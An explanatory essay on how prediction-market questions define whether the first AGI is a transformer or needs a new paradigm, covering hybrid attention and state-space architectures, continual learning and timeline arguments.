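Deep learning has already gone through several major changes in method. The roboticist Rodney Brooks puts about a decade between today's LLMs and 2012, when deep networks began to replace conventional programs for labelling images. In that decade, researchers invented the transformer and learned to train very large networks on text. Someone could have correctly predicted in 2012 that deep learning would produce the best conversational AI of the 2020s without foreseeing either advance.

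The same could be true of AGI. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI needs a new idea as important as the transformer, and a 92% chance that any such idea would still involve training many-layered networks. If no new idea is needed, the first AGI is certain to come from deep learning. This forecaster should give deep learning 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.92, or about 95%. Another forecaster thinks there is only a 10% chance that AGI needs a new idea, but a 50% chance that any such idea would abandon deep learning. This forecaster should also give deep learning 95% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5).

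These two people disagree about how closely AGI will resemble the systems that safety researchers study today. The first expects that methods designed for today's LLMs will probably have to work on an unfamiliar kind of network before AGI arrives. The second expects AGI to come from something close to today's systems, with a small chance that most of the researchers' work on neural networks won't apply at all.

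## How do the questions decide whether a system is a transformer?

Two Manifold users have written detailed definitions of a transformer, and some of today's models probably meet one but not the other. Robincvgr, who created *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, requires attention to do more than half of the work of moving information between tokens. Barnett's robotic-AGI market requires a particular set of parts, including self-attention, but permits many additions.

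| | Robincvgr's market | Barnett's robotic-AGI market |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Self-attention is the primary way information moves between positions | An encoder, a decoder or both, with multi-head self-attention, position-wise feed-forward networks and positional encoding |
| Linear attention | Counts as attention | Acceptable if it keeps the core function of self-attention |
| Recurrent, convolutional and state-space layers | Don't count as attention (the rules name Mamba, RWKV and S4) | Acceptable in combination with self-attention |
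| Hybrids | Attention needs more than half of the mixing, by parameter count in the relevant layers | No minimum share |
| Several models in one system | The model that does most of the reasoning and planning decides | The "main cognitive component" decides |
| Unclear or secret design | The developer's own description decides | NO unless strong evidence appears before 2100 |

In the original transformer, an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. GPT models keep only the decoder, which both definitions allow. Positional encoding marks each token's place in the sequence. Feed-forward networks process each token separately, so they don't mix information between tokens. They usually hold about two-thirds of the weights in a GPT-style layer. Hardly any transformer would pass Robincvgr's rule if its "relevant layers" included them, so the term has to mean only the mixing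 layers.

### Three ways to mix tokens

In full attention, the network computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then updates token *t* in three steps:

1. It compares the token's query with the key of every token *i* up to and including *t*, which gives the scores *q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ/√*d*, where *d* is the length of the vectors.
2. It exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The resulting weights *w*ₜᵢ add up to 1. This step is called the softmax.
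3. It adds up the values in those proportions: *y*ₜ = Σ *w*ₜᵢ*v*ᵢ.

The network has to store the keys and values of the whole text, and a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons, so developers want methods that use less memory and computation. Kimi K3, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 mixing layers. According to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, an article from a project that makes software for running LLMs, a request of a million tokens would take about 105 GB of memory on one GPU if all 93 layers used full attention. Only 24 of them do, which cuts this to about 27 GB.

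Linear attention avoids the growing memory. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential in step 2 with a simple product, φ(*q*ₜ)·φ(*k*ᵢ), where φ is a fixed function applied to each vector. The query can then come outside the sum, and what remains is a table *S* whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The network updates the table once per token and reads from it:

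*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + φ(*k*ₜ)*v*ₜᵀ

*y*ₜ = φ(*q*ₜ)ᵀ*S*ₜ

(The full version also divides *y*ₜ by a running total so that the weights still add up to 1.) After each update, the network can discard the token. But it can no longer look up an earlier token separately, because the table holds the sum of everything written to it. In SGLang's example, a text first places a man called Zhang San in Beijing and later moves him to Shanghai. A network that only adds to its table will probably retrieve a blend of the two cities.

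State-space layers come from a different line of research, but they also carry a state of fixed size, *h*:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜᵀ*h*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new input, *A* controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, *B* controls how the input enters the state, and *C* controls what the layer reads out. In Mamba, *A*, *B* and *C* can change from token to token, so the layer can retain a name and ignore a filler word.

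### One layer on both lists

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, proved that some state-space layers and some attention layers perform the same computation. Suppose *A*ₜ is a single number *a*ₜ between 0 and 1, so that the whole state fades at the same rate. Writing out the recurrence gives

*y*ₜ = Σ (*a*ₜ × … × *a*ᵢ₊₁)(*C*ₜ·*B*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ

If we call *C* the query, *B* the key and *x* the value, this is linear attention in which older tokens count for less. If *a* is always 1, older tokens keep their full weight and the formula is the plain linear attention of 2020, except that it lacks the final division, which a second run of the same calculation can supply.

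An example with ordinary numbers in place of vectors shows how the state-space and attention computations reach the same answer. It has three tokens with keys 1, 2 and 1 and values 3, 1 and 4, a fading factor of 0.5, and a query of 2 at the third token. In the state-space computation, the state is 3 after the first token, 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 3.5 after the second, and 0.5 × 3.5 + 1 × 4 = 5.75 after the third. Multiplying the last state by the query gives 11.5. In the attention computation, the three scores are 2, 4 and 2, which fade to 0.5, 2 and 2. The weighted sum of the values is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 4, which is also 11.5.

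Dao and Gu built the Mamba-2 layer on this equivalence. Robincvgr's rules exclude Mamba-2 because it is a kind of Mamba, but arguably also include it because it performs a kind of linear attention. Dao and Gu also proved that any attention method of the kind Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced is a state-space model if it has a fast recurrent form. Their results don't extend to the softmax attention in ordinary transformers. The original Mamba also doesn't reduce to the simple formula above, because it lets parts of its state fade at different rates.

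Excluding everything that can be written as a recurrence wouldn't help. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that even a GPT-style softmax layer is a recurrent network in theory, although its state would have to be infinitely large. A more practical test is whether the layer's memory grows with the text, as it does in full attention but not in linear attention or Mamba-2. That seems the most sensible technical distinction, but Robincvgr can't adopt it without breaking the market's rules, which explicitly count linear attention.

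### 48 layers, 12 of them with full attention

Suppose the first AGI has 48 mixing layers of equal size. Twelve use full attention, and 36 use a recurrence that can be classed as either linear attention or a state-space layer. If Robincvgr classes the 36 as linear attention, attention does 100% of the mixing and the market resolves YES. If they are classed as state-space layers, attention does only 25% and the market resolves NO. The system probably passes Barnett's definition either way, because it contains self-attention and the definition permits the other layers as additions.

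If the 36 are state-space layers, counting parameters instead of layers changes the answer to YES only if each full-attention layer has more than three times as many parameters as each state-space layer. But attention layers can have fewer parameters. The dimensions that NVIDIA published in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) imply about 36 million mixing parameters in an attention layer and about 110 million in a Mamba-2 layer.

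The example is close to what developers now build. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three recurrent layers and one full-attention layer, and its 122-billion-parameter version has 48 mixing layers. The table gives the layer counts for five recent hybrids. The counts for Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Those for Nemotron 3 Nano come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), and those for K3 come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

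| Model | Full-attention layers | Other mixing layers | Share with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H 8B (NVIDIA) | 4 | 24 Mamba-2 | 14% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | 6 | 23 Mamba-2 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5 122B (Alibaba) | 12 | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 25% |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | 7 | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 26% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 24 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 26% |

Published percentages can be lower because some researchers include feed-forward layers in the total. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), for instance, puts the attention share of Nemotron-H at about 8% (4 of 52 layers). Full attention makes up well under half of the layers in all of these models, however the layers are counted, so whether they qualify as transformers depends on the other layers.

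Going by names, the two NVIDIA models fail Robincvgr's test because Mamba is on the excluded list, and the other three pass. Moonshot introduced its layer in *Kimi Linear* as "a linear attention mechanism", and K3's model card lists all 93 mixing layers as attention layers.

The mathematics gives little support for putting the boundary there. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Qwen3.5, corrects the flaw in the Zhang San example by checking what its table already holds before it writes:

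1. It fades the old table: *D* = *a*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁.
2. It reads what the faded table holds for the current key: *r* = *D*ᵀ*k*ₜ.
3. It writes only the difference between the new value and the old one: *S*ₜ = *D* + βₜ*k*ₜ(*v*ₜ − *r*)ᵀ.

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At β = 1, with a key of length 1, Shanghai fully replaces Beijing. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) also gives each row of the table its own fading rate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet if all the rates are equal.

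Without the subtraction of *r*, the table only fades and adds, which is Mamba-2's rule. Mamba-2 is therefore closer to the linear attention of 2020 than Gated DeltaNet or KDA is, yet of the three, the market excludes only Mamba-2 by name. KDA can also be written in the state-space form, with *A*ₜ = (*I* − βₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ)Diag(αₜ), where αₜ holds the fading rates, so there is a respectable argument for counting K3 as a state-space model.

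Researchers' terminology doesn't settle whether a system is a transformer. Su and colleagues discuss Nemotron-H under the heading of "hybrid linear attention", although elsewhere they distinguish linear-attention hybrids from state-space ones. NVIDIA calls the Nemotron 3 family "hybrid Mamba-Transformer" models, while *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes them as having only "a select few" self-attention layers. A trader could cite the word "Mamba" in that name to argue for NO, or "Transformer" to argue for YES.

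The ambiguity could account for much of the uncertainty in the market's price. In an invented example, a trader gives a 25% chance that the first AGI uses full attention throughout, 55% that it is a hybrid like K3, and 20% that it is something else. The chance of YES is then 80% if the linear layers count and 25% if they don't. This trader would arrive at the February 2026 price of 44% by giving about a 35% chance that Robincvgr would count them. Another trader who was certain of the rules could also arrive at 44% because of uncertainty about the technology.

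Hybrids are also common enough for this to matter. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* said in late 2025 that the largest and most capable open-weight LLMs (models anyone can download) were still standard transformers. K3 was the largest open-weight model when it came out. In hfviewer (2026), a catalogue of more than 2,400 models, 29% of the new models covered in one quarter of 2026 had linear-attention layers, up from almost none a year earlier.

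### Does a quarter of the layers do a quarter of the work?

Robincvgr's definition asks for the "primary mechanism" for combining information but measures it by parameters. The two could give different answers, since a few full-attention layers might do the most important combining with few of the parameters. Su and colleagues write that a fixed-size state limits a model's capacity, especially on tasks that require recalling details from the text, and hybrids keep some full attention to make up for this.

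In six hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers, they also deleted just the four largest numbers in the spikes that enter each full-attention layer. Average accuracy fell by 22% to 64%, depending on the model. The full-attention layers therefore depend heavily on a few inputs, and the models depend on those layers. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of the mixing each kind of layer does, so it can't show that full attention does more than half of it.

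Their other measurements suggest that hybrids gradually become more like ordinary transformers as the share of full-attention layers rises. In a transformer, a handful of internal values stay extremely large through most of the middle layers. In 1.3-billion-parameter hybrids with one full-attention layer in twelve, these values surge just before each full-attention layer and then drop, on average, to between 7% and 27% of the peak. With one in three, they stay at 78% to 93%. On this measure, a model could closely resemble a transformer while falling well short of the market's one-half threshold.

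### What Barnett's list of parts allows

Barnett's definition sets no percentage, so it avoids the percentage problem. It permits changes such as memory and state layers, recurrent connections, and convolutional or recurrent layers "in combination with self-attention mechanisms". Read literally, the definition could count a system with one self-attention layer and 47 recurrent ones as a transformer. The requirement that the architecture be transformer-like "at its core" presumably rules this out, but one commenter asked what those words mean when a large system contains several transformers and other parts but has no obvious core. The copy of the market page doesn't show a reply.

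The list is stricter about positional encoding. Barnett permits different methods of encoding position but doesn't mention leaving it out. Full attention compares tokens without regard to their order, so designers traditionally add information about position. K3 omits positional encoding everywhere, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it the first frontier-level model he knows of to do so. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also describes a model without positional embeddings.

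A literal reading would therefore exclude K3 for lacking a part that few people consider essential. A good reply is that K3's recurrent layers supply the order of the tokens, because, as SGLang explains, a distant token has faded more times than a recent one. Dao and Gu also describe the fading factors as a replacement for positional encoding. If Barnett accepts this, K3 meets one of the definition's basic requirements through its recurrent layers, which the definition treats as optional.

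Other changes to attention are easier to classify. In November 2026, Moonshot replaced the 24 full-attention layers of K3 with sparse attention to make K3.1 Pro. In each of these layers, a small learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the layer attends only to those. Barnett's rules list sparse attention as acceptable, and Robincvgr's cover it as a "direct variant" of attention. The 69 KDA layers are unchanged, so the dispute about them also applies to K3.1 Pro.

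### When the architecture is secret

All of these calculations require layer counts, which are public because the developers of these hybrids released their weights. If the first AGI is a closed model, its developer may disclose only its name and some test results.

Robincvgr's rules then rely on the developer's description. A system counts as a transformer if its developers market or describe it as one, and doesn't count if they market it as "post-transformer" or as an alternative architecture. This test doesn't cover developers who do neither. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), described the model as built on Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, and left further details to a later technical report. It didn't call K3 a transformer or present it as a successor to transformers. Attention Residuals wouldn't help settle the question, because they let a layer draw on earlier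 layers, not on other tokens. Moonshot released the weights within two weeks, but a company with a closed model might never provide the missing details.

A product can also keep its name after its design changes. The T in GPT stands for "transformer". If OpenAI gradually replaced most of the attention in its models with state-space layers and kept the name, a trader could argue that the company still described its product as a transformer. A start-up with a slightly modified transformer, on the other hand, has a commercial reason to advertise it as something new. The fallback therefore gives the developer's marketing department some control over the result, especially when outsiders can't check the design.

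Barnett's market puts the burden of proof on YES, but it accepts credible reports as well as academic publications, so a well-sourced leak might be enough. The deadline is 2100, so the system's architecture would probably become public in time, though that could take decades. If it stayed secret, Robincvgr's market could resolve YES and Barnett's NO for a system that everyone called a transformer.

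### Diffusion, loops and groups of models

Most language models write one token after another. A diffusion language model drafts a whole passage with gaps, then fills in and revises it over several passes. Red Hat (2026) explains that the model uses bidirectional attention at each pass, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it. Diffusion is a way of producing the output, and the underlying network can be an ordinary transformer without the restriction to earlier tokens.

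A diffusion model built from transformer layers passes Robincvgr's test, which concerns only how tokens exchange information. Barnett's list expressly allows "non-autoregressive methods for parallel decoding". But Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* gives "Mamba, Diffusion" as examples of non-transformer technology. An AGI of this kind could therefore count as a transformer in two markets and as a replacement for transformers in the third. Diffusion is not an architecture, so listing it as an alternative to transformers is a mistake, unless the market's creator meant only diffusion models built from something else.

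Some models run the same layers more than once. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice. This recurrence is through the depth of the network, not along the text, so it shouldn't disqualify a model under Robincvgr's rules. But it means that counting parameters can misrepresent attention's share of the computation. If a network had 10 attention layers that run three times and 12 state-space layers of the same size that run once, attention would have 10/22, or 45%, of the mixing parameters. The market would therefore resolve NO, even though attention would account for 30 of the 42 mixing steps, or 71%.

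Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, raise a smaller problem of wording. Robincvgr accepts them "if their underlying experts use attention-based processing". In K3 and Nemotron 3, the experts replace the feed-forward layers and contain no attention. The creator most likely meant that adding experts doesn't stop a transformer from being one, and resolving the market on the literal text would be perverse.

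The first AGI may be several models working together. Robincvgr would consult "credible technical sources" and judge the system by the model that does most of its reasoning and planning, ignoring any separate mechanism for retrieving documents. If a transformer makes the plans and a Mamba model summarises long records for it, the answer is YES. If three models with different designs propose solutions and criticise each other's work, it's possible that none of them does most of the reasoning, and the rules don't cover that case.

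## How do the questions separate current methods from a new paradigm?

In November 2020, LessWrong users put probabilities on three routes to AGI: deep learning "with small variations", one to three more insights on a similar level to deep learning, or more than three such insights. The post's author gave a future GPT model plus reinforcement learning and more scale as an example of the first route, and called the other two self-explanatory.

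One commenter didn't find them self-explanatory and asked what other people were counting as an insight of that size. The commenter offered this ranking:

- Past advances on the level of deep learning: the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning, and the artificial neuron itself.
- Possible future advances on that level: a successor to backpropagation (the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error), a successor to the Q-learning family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, a different recipe for the neuron, and full brain simulation.
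- Major advances below that level: a way to learn from several senses at once without labels, for example, or a solution to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network.
- Grey areas: breakthroughs in the automated design of networks, or in networks that read and write an external memory.

Transformers aren't on the list. They would probably rank as a smaller advance by its standard, because they use the same artificial neurons as earlier networks and learn by the same backpropagation. A forecaster who relied on this list would classify an AGI that needed another invention as big as the transformer under "small variations", while someone who ranks the transformer alongside deep learning would classify it under "one to three more insights". Another reader was surprised that so many people expected to need insights on this level, and guessed that they didn't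 think deep learning was a big deal. The forecasts therefore reflect both what people think AGI requires and how important they think deep learning was.

### Five later wordings

The later questions don't count insights. Most of them test whether the system still belongs to a familiar category.

Isaac King's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, open on Manifold by early 2024, resolves YES if at least one possible architecture is "unambiguously" both an LLM and an AGI. It must be possible to train and run that architecture with all the computing power in the world on the day the market opened. This date limits the hardware but not the methods, so an LLM design invented in 2035 could count if the older computers could have trained and run it. A plain transformer that needed ten times that much computing power couldn't. If people disagree about what an LLM or an AGI is, Manifold users will vote.

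King also requires the system to be usefully fast. A user called Mira had proposed setting a transformer's weights so that, when run in a loop, it would work through every possible program at once, including any that are AGIs. King replied that each sub-program might be an LLM but the overarching program hardly was, and tightened the rules to exclude a system that would take 1,000 years to answer a question.

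RedderThanEver's Manifold market, *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, is closer to what most people mean by "current methods". It resolves YES if an AI based on "the current LLM framework" handles diverse tasks without task-specific training, reasons about as well as an average adult, and passes a recognised AGI benchmark such as a general Turing test. It resolves NO if AGI requires a model outside that framework, or if AI researchers agree that refining existing models can't produce AGI. The second NO condition could settle the market too early, because researchers might agree in 2028 and be wrong.

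A trader asked whether the framework would still include a system with explicit representations of goals, plans and memories. RedderThanEver answered that it would if the core was still an LLM. The framework allows memory, separate models for images and sound, evaluators that check the output, and prompts that split a request into parts. But if Google reached AGI with something like AlphaGo, the market would resolve NO even if an LLM wrote that system's text, because the LLM wouldn't be making the decisions.

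RedderThanEver didn't say what date "current" refers to. The wording on Manifold was the same in May 2026, though the leading LLMs had changed a good deal by then. If "current" means the LLMs that existed when the market opened, any later change in training could be a reason to resolve NO. If it means the LLMs in use just before AGI arrives, almost any gradual path to AGI would resolve YES.

ChinmayTheMathGuy's market on whether transformers are "the last technology to do all of ML" offers four answers instead of two:

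1. Yes, transformers scale the best.
2. No, but transformers are still key, and the breakthroughs build on them.
3. No, but the new technology is still a large foundation model, such as Mamba or diffusion.
4. No, AGI needs a paradigm shift, such as JEPA.

Two statements prompted the question. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, said when he left that transformers were "pretty clearly not" the last technology. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning or better memory, but disagreed that large foundation models were a dead end. Tworek's remark fits any of the last three answers, and Hassabis's fits the second and third.

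JEPA is a poor example for the fourth answer. This design, which Yann LeCun promotes, trains a network to predict abstract representations of missing data instead of the data itself. Meta's researchers built their JEPA models for images and video out of transformers, so an AGI of this kind would fit the second answer as well as the fourth. The Manifold market also has AI-written criteria, which its creator labels "low weight". These cover only YES and NO, so they don't help in choosing between the three versions of NO.

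James Grugett, a co-founder of Manifold, set a much lower threshold in Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* He counts the move from next-token prediction to OpenAI's o-series reasoning models as one change of paradigm and asks traders when the next will come. A near-infinite context window or an "autonomous agent API" would qualify, but smarter models or larger context windows would not. Commenters suggested models that reason without writing words and models that update continuously.

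Tetraspace set the highest threshold, in Manifold's *If AI has an okay outcome because of a new paradigm*. The market counts any paradigm other than deep learning as new, explicitly including those already known. Hand-written rules would therefore qualify, although they are older than deep learning, but a deep-learning successor to the transformer would not. The market resolves N/A if the AI that shapes the future is built on deep learning, or on a "son-of-deep-learning" that is not at all under human control. The rules don't define "son-of-deep-learning", but it presumably covers a new kind of AI invented by deep-learning systems.

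### What "current" has meant since 2020

When LessWrong users made their forecasts, the leading language models learned mainly by predicting the next token, and their developers then froze the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, recounts that work in 2020 showed such a model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. This became known as in-context learning.

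Reinforcement learning for reasoning became the next big step in 2024. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its working, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts solve a problem, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Gradient descent then makes the successful working more likely and the rest less likely, without requiring a change to the architecture.

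This is clearly a small variation under the LessWrong set, whose author gave GPT plus reinforcement learning as the example. The result would also still be an LLM under the terms of King's market. Under Grugett's later wording, however, the same step was a whole paradigm. So a forecaster who said in 2020 that AGI would need no new paradigm could have been right by the LessWrong standard but already wrong by Grugett's.

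The people who build these systems also change their views on where current methods end and a new paradigm begins, as Tworek did. According to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), Tworek was once one of the strongest believers in reinforcement learning and thought that doing it at large scale was the last missing piece. Tworek is now working on a next-generation architecture and says that large-scale reinforcement learning hasn't led to AGI.

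Agents that use tools came next. The 2020 questions would count such an agent, an LLM in a software scaffold, as a variation, because nobody would consider the scaffold comparable to the invention of deep learning. RedderThanEver's clarification also allows such agents.

King's market is less clear. One trader asked about AutoGPT, an early agent that used an LLM to form plans and decide what to do next, with hand-coded short-term and long-term memory. Another argued that OpenAI's agents were probably not "unambiguously" LLMs, just as a car is not a motor with seats. King's reply to Mira about the overarching program somewhat supports this view. A trader on the other side pointed out that people use tools too, and that an LLM that learns to use them is applying its own general ability.

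Under Grugett's wording, agents count as a new paradigm. Developers can now use an API to rent LLM agents that work for hours, so on a literal reading the next paradigm has already arrived. The market, which Manifold's staff will resolve, was still open in July 2025.

### Models that learn after deployment

Most LLMs still don't learn from their work the way an employee does. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as "largely static", with knowledge that stops at a fixed date. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic.

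Updating the weights is difficult because a network stores everything it knows in the same numbers. Training on a second task changes weights that the first task relied on, so the network can lose the old skill as it gains the new one. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Common remedies include mixing in old examples and penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Google's proposal adds a sleep phase, in which the model integrates new knowledge while limiting what it forgets.

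Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and have the system store written notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that turn feedback from each episode into short notes on what they learned, then retrieve the relevant ones later. With corrections as feedback, one model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The researchers also swapped the notes of two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points with Claude's notes, and Claude's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral's.

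If a different model can be swapped in and use the same notes, much of what the system learned on the job is in a text file outside the LLM. RedderThanEver's rules allow memory, so they permit this. In King's market, a voter could reasonably say that the LLM alone wouldn't be an AGI and that the LLM with its notes isn't unambiguously an LLM.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested learning in context together with learning through weight updates. They used agents built on the small model Qwen3.5-9B and gave them 109 tasks from four environments, such as a single code repository or a single database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Without any learning, the agents averaged 28.8%. Replaying earlier attempts in the context raised the average to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by GRPO raised it to 51.6%.

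These agents have all the ingredients that people argue about: a pretrained LLM, reinforcement learning, weights that change in use, and a scaffold. None of these required an insight on the level of deep learning, and it is hard to see the weight updates as a break with current methods. The updates changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original model intact. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of the size used would add about 262,000, or 1.6%.

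On the other hand, nearly all of the improvement came from context, and the weight updates added only 2.2 points. Agents that relied on context alone often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, and the updates helped restore these habits. This is useful, but it's a long way from an AI that masters a profession by practising it, which might require new methods.

Patel (2025) expected a larger break from current methods, arguing in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if developers were close to a human-like learner, the whole approach of training models on verifiable outcomes was "doomed". Labs were paying for practice environments to teach models skills such as using a browser or Excel, and a human-like learner wouldn't need to be taught each skill in advance. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn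 continuously from their own experience instead of from people. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm called continual backprop.

RedderThanEver's market would presumably resolve NO if Sutton and Javed's company built the AGI, because the system's decisions wouldn't come from an LLM. The system would still belong to the old paradigm under Tetraspace's rule if it used a deep network, as continual backprop suggests it would.

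The term "continual learning" is too broad to settle whether a system is a variation on current methods or a new paradigm. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) concludes that continual learning isn't a single capability, and that some changes in the world require new weights while scaffolding can handle others. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by when the system learns, where it keeps what it has learned, and what drives the update. A forecaster would learn much more about an AGI from those three details than from the label.

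A change that most questions would count as a variation on current methods could still disrupt safety research. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, static base model. If a model keeps learning after it is tested, the results may be a poor guide to the version a company has a few days later.

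### Would a new paradigm slow AI down?

People often cite the need for a new paradigm as a reason to think AGI is far away. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander disputed this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He lists the landmarks on the way to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. For Alexander, the important question is how far back AGI and LLMs have a common ancestor. LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, which would put the split between 2010 and 2017.

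Alexander then estimates how long the next such advance might take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for cases in which someone knows only how long a situation has lasted. If it has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts at least *x* more is *t*/(*t* + *x*), which is one half when *x* = *t* and three quarters when *x* = *t*/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for something as important, with a 25% chance of three years or less. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, then sixteen years old, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of about five years or less.

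The second part of the argument doesn't depend on those numbers. Labs have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. If that improvement stopped, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while labs tried the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume where it left off. Labs already own the computers, so they could scale up a promising idea much faster than they scaled up the transformer. On this view, the best forecast is to extend the LLM trend line, even if the first AGI isn't an LLM.

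Some replies criticized the arithmetic. One commenter noted that in 2007 the same rule would have predicted another forty years without a breakthrough, and in 2011 only one more year. A reply defended giving more weight to recent gaps, because the pace may have changed. Others complained that the list leaves out backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986. The choice of landmarks determines the gaps, so Alexander's estimates share the LessWrong questions' weakness of depending on which advances count as big.

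Other commenters doubted that labs could switch so quickly. One thought that LLMs were taking so much money that universities would first have to develop the next paradigm to the level of GPT-2. Another answered that Sutskever, LeCun, Mira Murati and David Silver had each raised more than a billion dollars for start-ups, though people disagreed about how far those companies had moved away from LLMs. A third expected the delay to spread over six to twelve months, because labs can keep improving an old base model with further training while they look for a new one.

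A trend line also leaves out practical obstacles. For example, if each customer's model learns on the job, each customer needs a separate copy and may have to start again whenever the developer releases a better base model. Alexander shows that a new paradigm need not mean a long wait, but "a few months" is a guess.

If Alexander is right, RedderThanEver's market could resolve NO even if AGI arrives on the schedule that LLM trends suggest, so a low price in that market is compatible with short timelines.

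### One system under every wording

Suppose the first AGI is a pretrained transformer that its developers trained by reinforcement learning to reason. It updates its weights by gradient descent while in use, and it acts through a scaffold. For the table, suppose also that it passes each question's test of AGI.

| Question | Likely classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2020 | Deep learning with small variations | The updates depend on an insight as large as deep learning |
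| King | An LLM, so YES | Voters think the scaffold makes it less than "unambiguously" an LLM, or it needs more computing power than the world had when the market opened |
| RedderThanEver | A tweaked LLM, so YES | Researchers see learning in use as a breakthrough that departs from the path of current LLMs |
| ChinmayTheMathGuy | "No, but transformers are still key" | The creator sees learning in use as a refinement, which would make the answer "Yes" |
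| Grugett | A new paradigm after reasoning | Manifold's staff decide that agents were already the next paradigm, or that the updates are too minor |
| Tetraspace | Not a new paradigm, so N/A | Very little, since the system is built on deep learning |

Two people could agree on every technical detail of this machine and still disagree about whether AGI had needed a new paradigm, with one citing Grugett's wording and the other citing Tetraspace's.

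The weight updates and the scaffold cause most of the doubtful entries. Pretraining and reinforcement learning create doubt only in Grugett's market, where they mark the starting point. The updates matter most in ChinmayTheMathGuy's market, because Hassabis named continual learning as one of the missing breakthroughs. If the system kept its weights fixed and took notes instead, the first answer would become more plausible in that market, and the dispute in King's market would be over whether the notes are part of the LLM.

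### Clearer ways to write the question

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, traders have coined a rude word for someone who makes a good prediction but loses on a technicality of the rules. Question writers can reduce such losses but can't prevent them entirely when nobody has built the system they're asking about.

A dated list of allowed methods would define "current". A question written today could count an AGI as built with current methods if it relies only on text pretraining, reinforcement learning, self-attention or recurrent layers, tools, written memory, and weight updates by gradient descent, as developers used them in December 2026. The question would also need a rule for unlisted techniques, because the first AGI will probably contain at least one minor technique that isn't on the list. A sensible rule is to ignore an unlisted technique unless the system fails the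 AGI test without it.

The list's level of detail also matters. If it named "GRPO" instead of "reinforcement learning", a small change to the formula would count as a new paradigm, and if it named only "neural networks", almost nothing would. The list also shouldn't include a method just because someone had published it by the cut-off. Many published ideas have never worked at scale, and making one of them work may be the breakthrough that people are forecasting.

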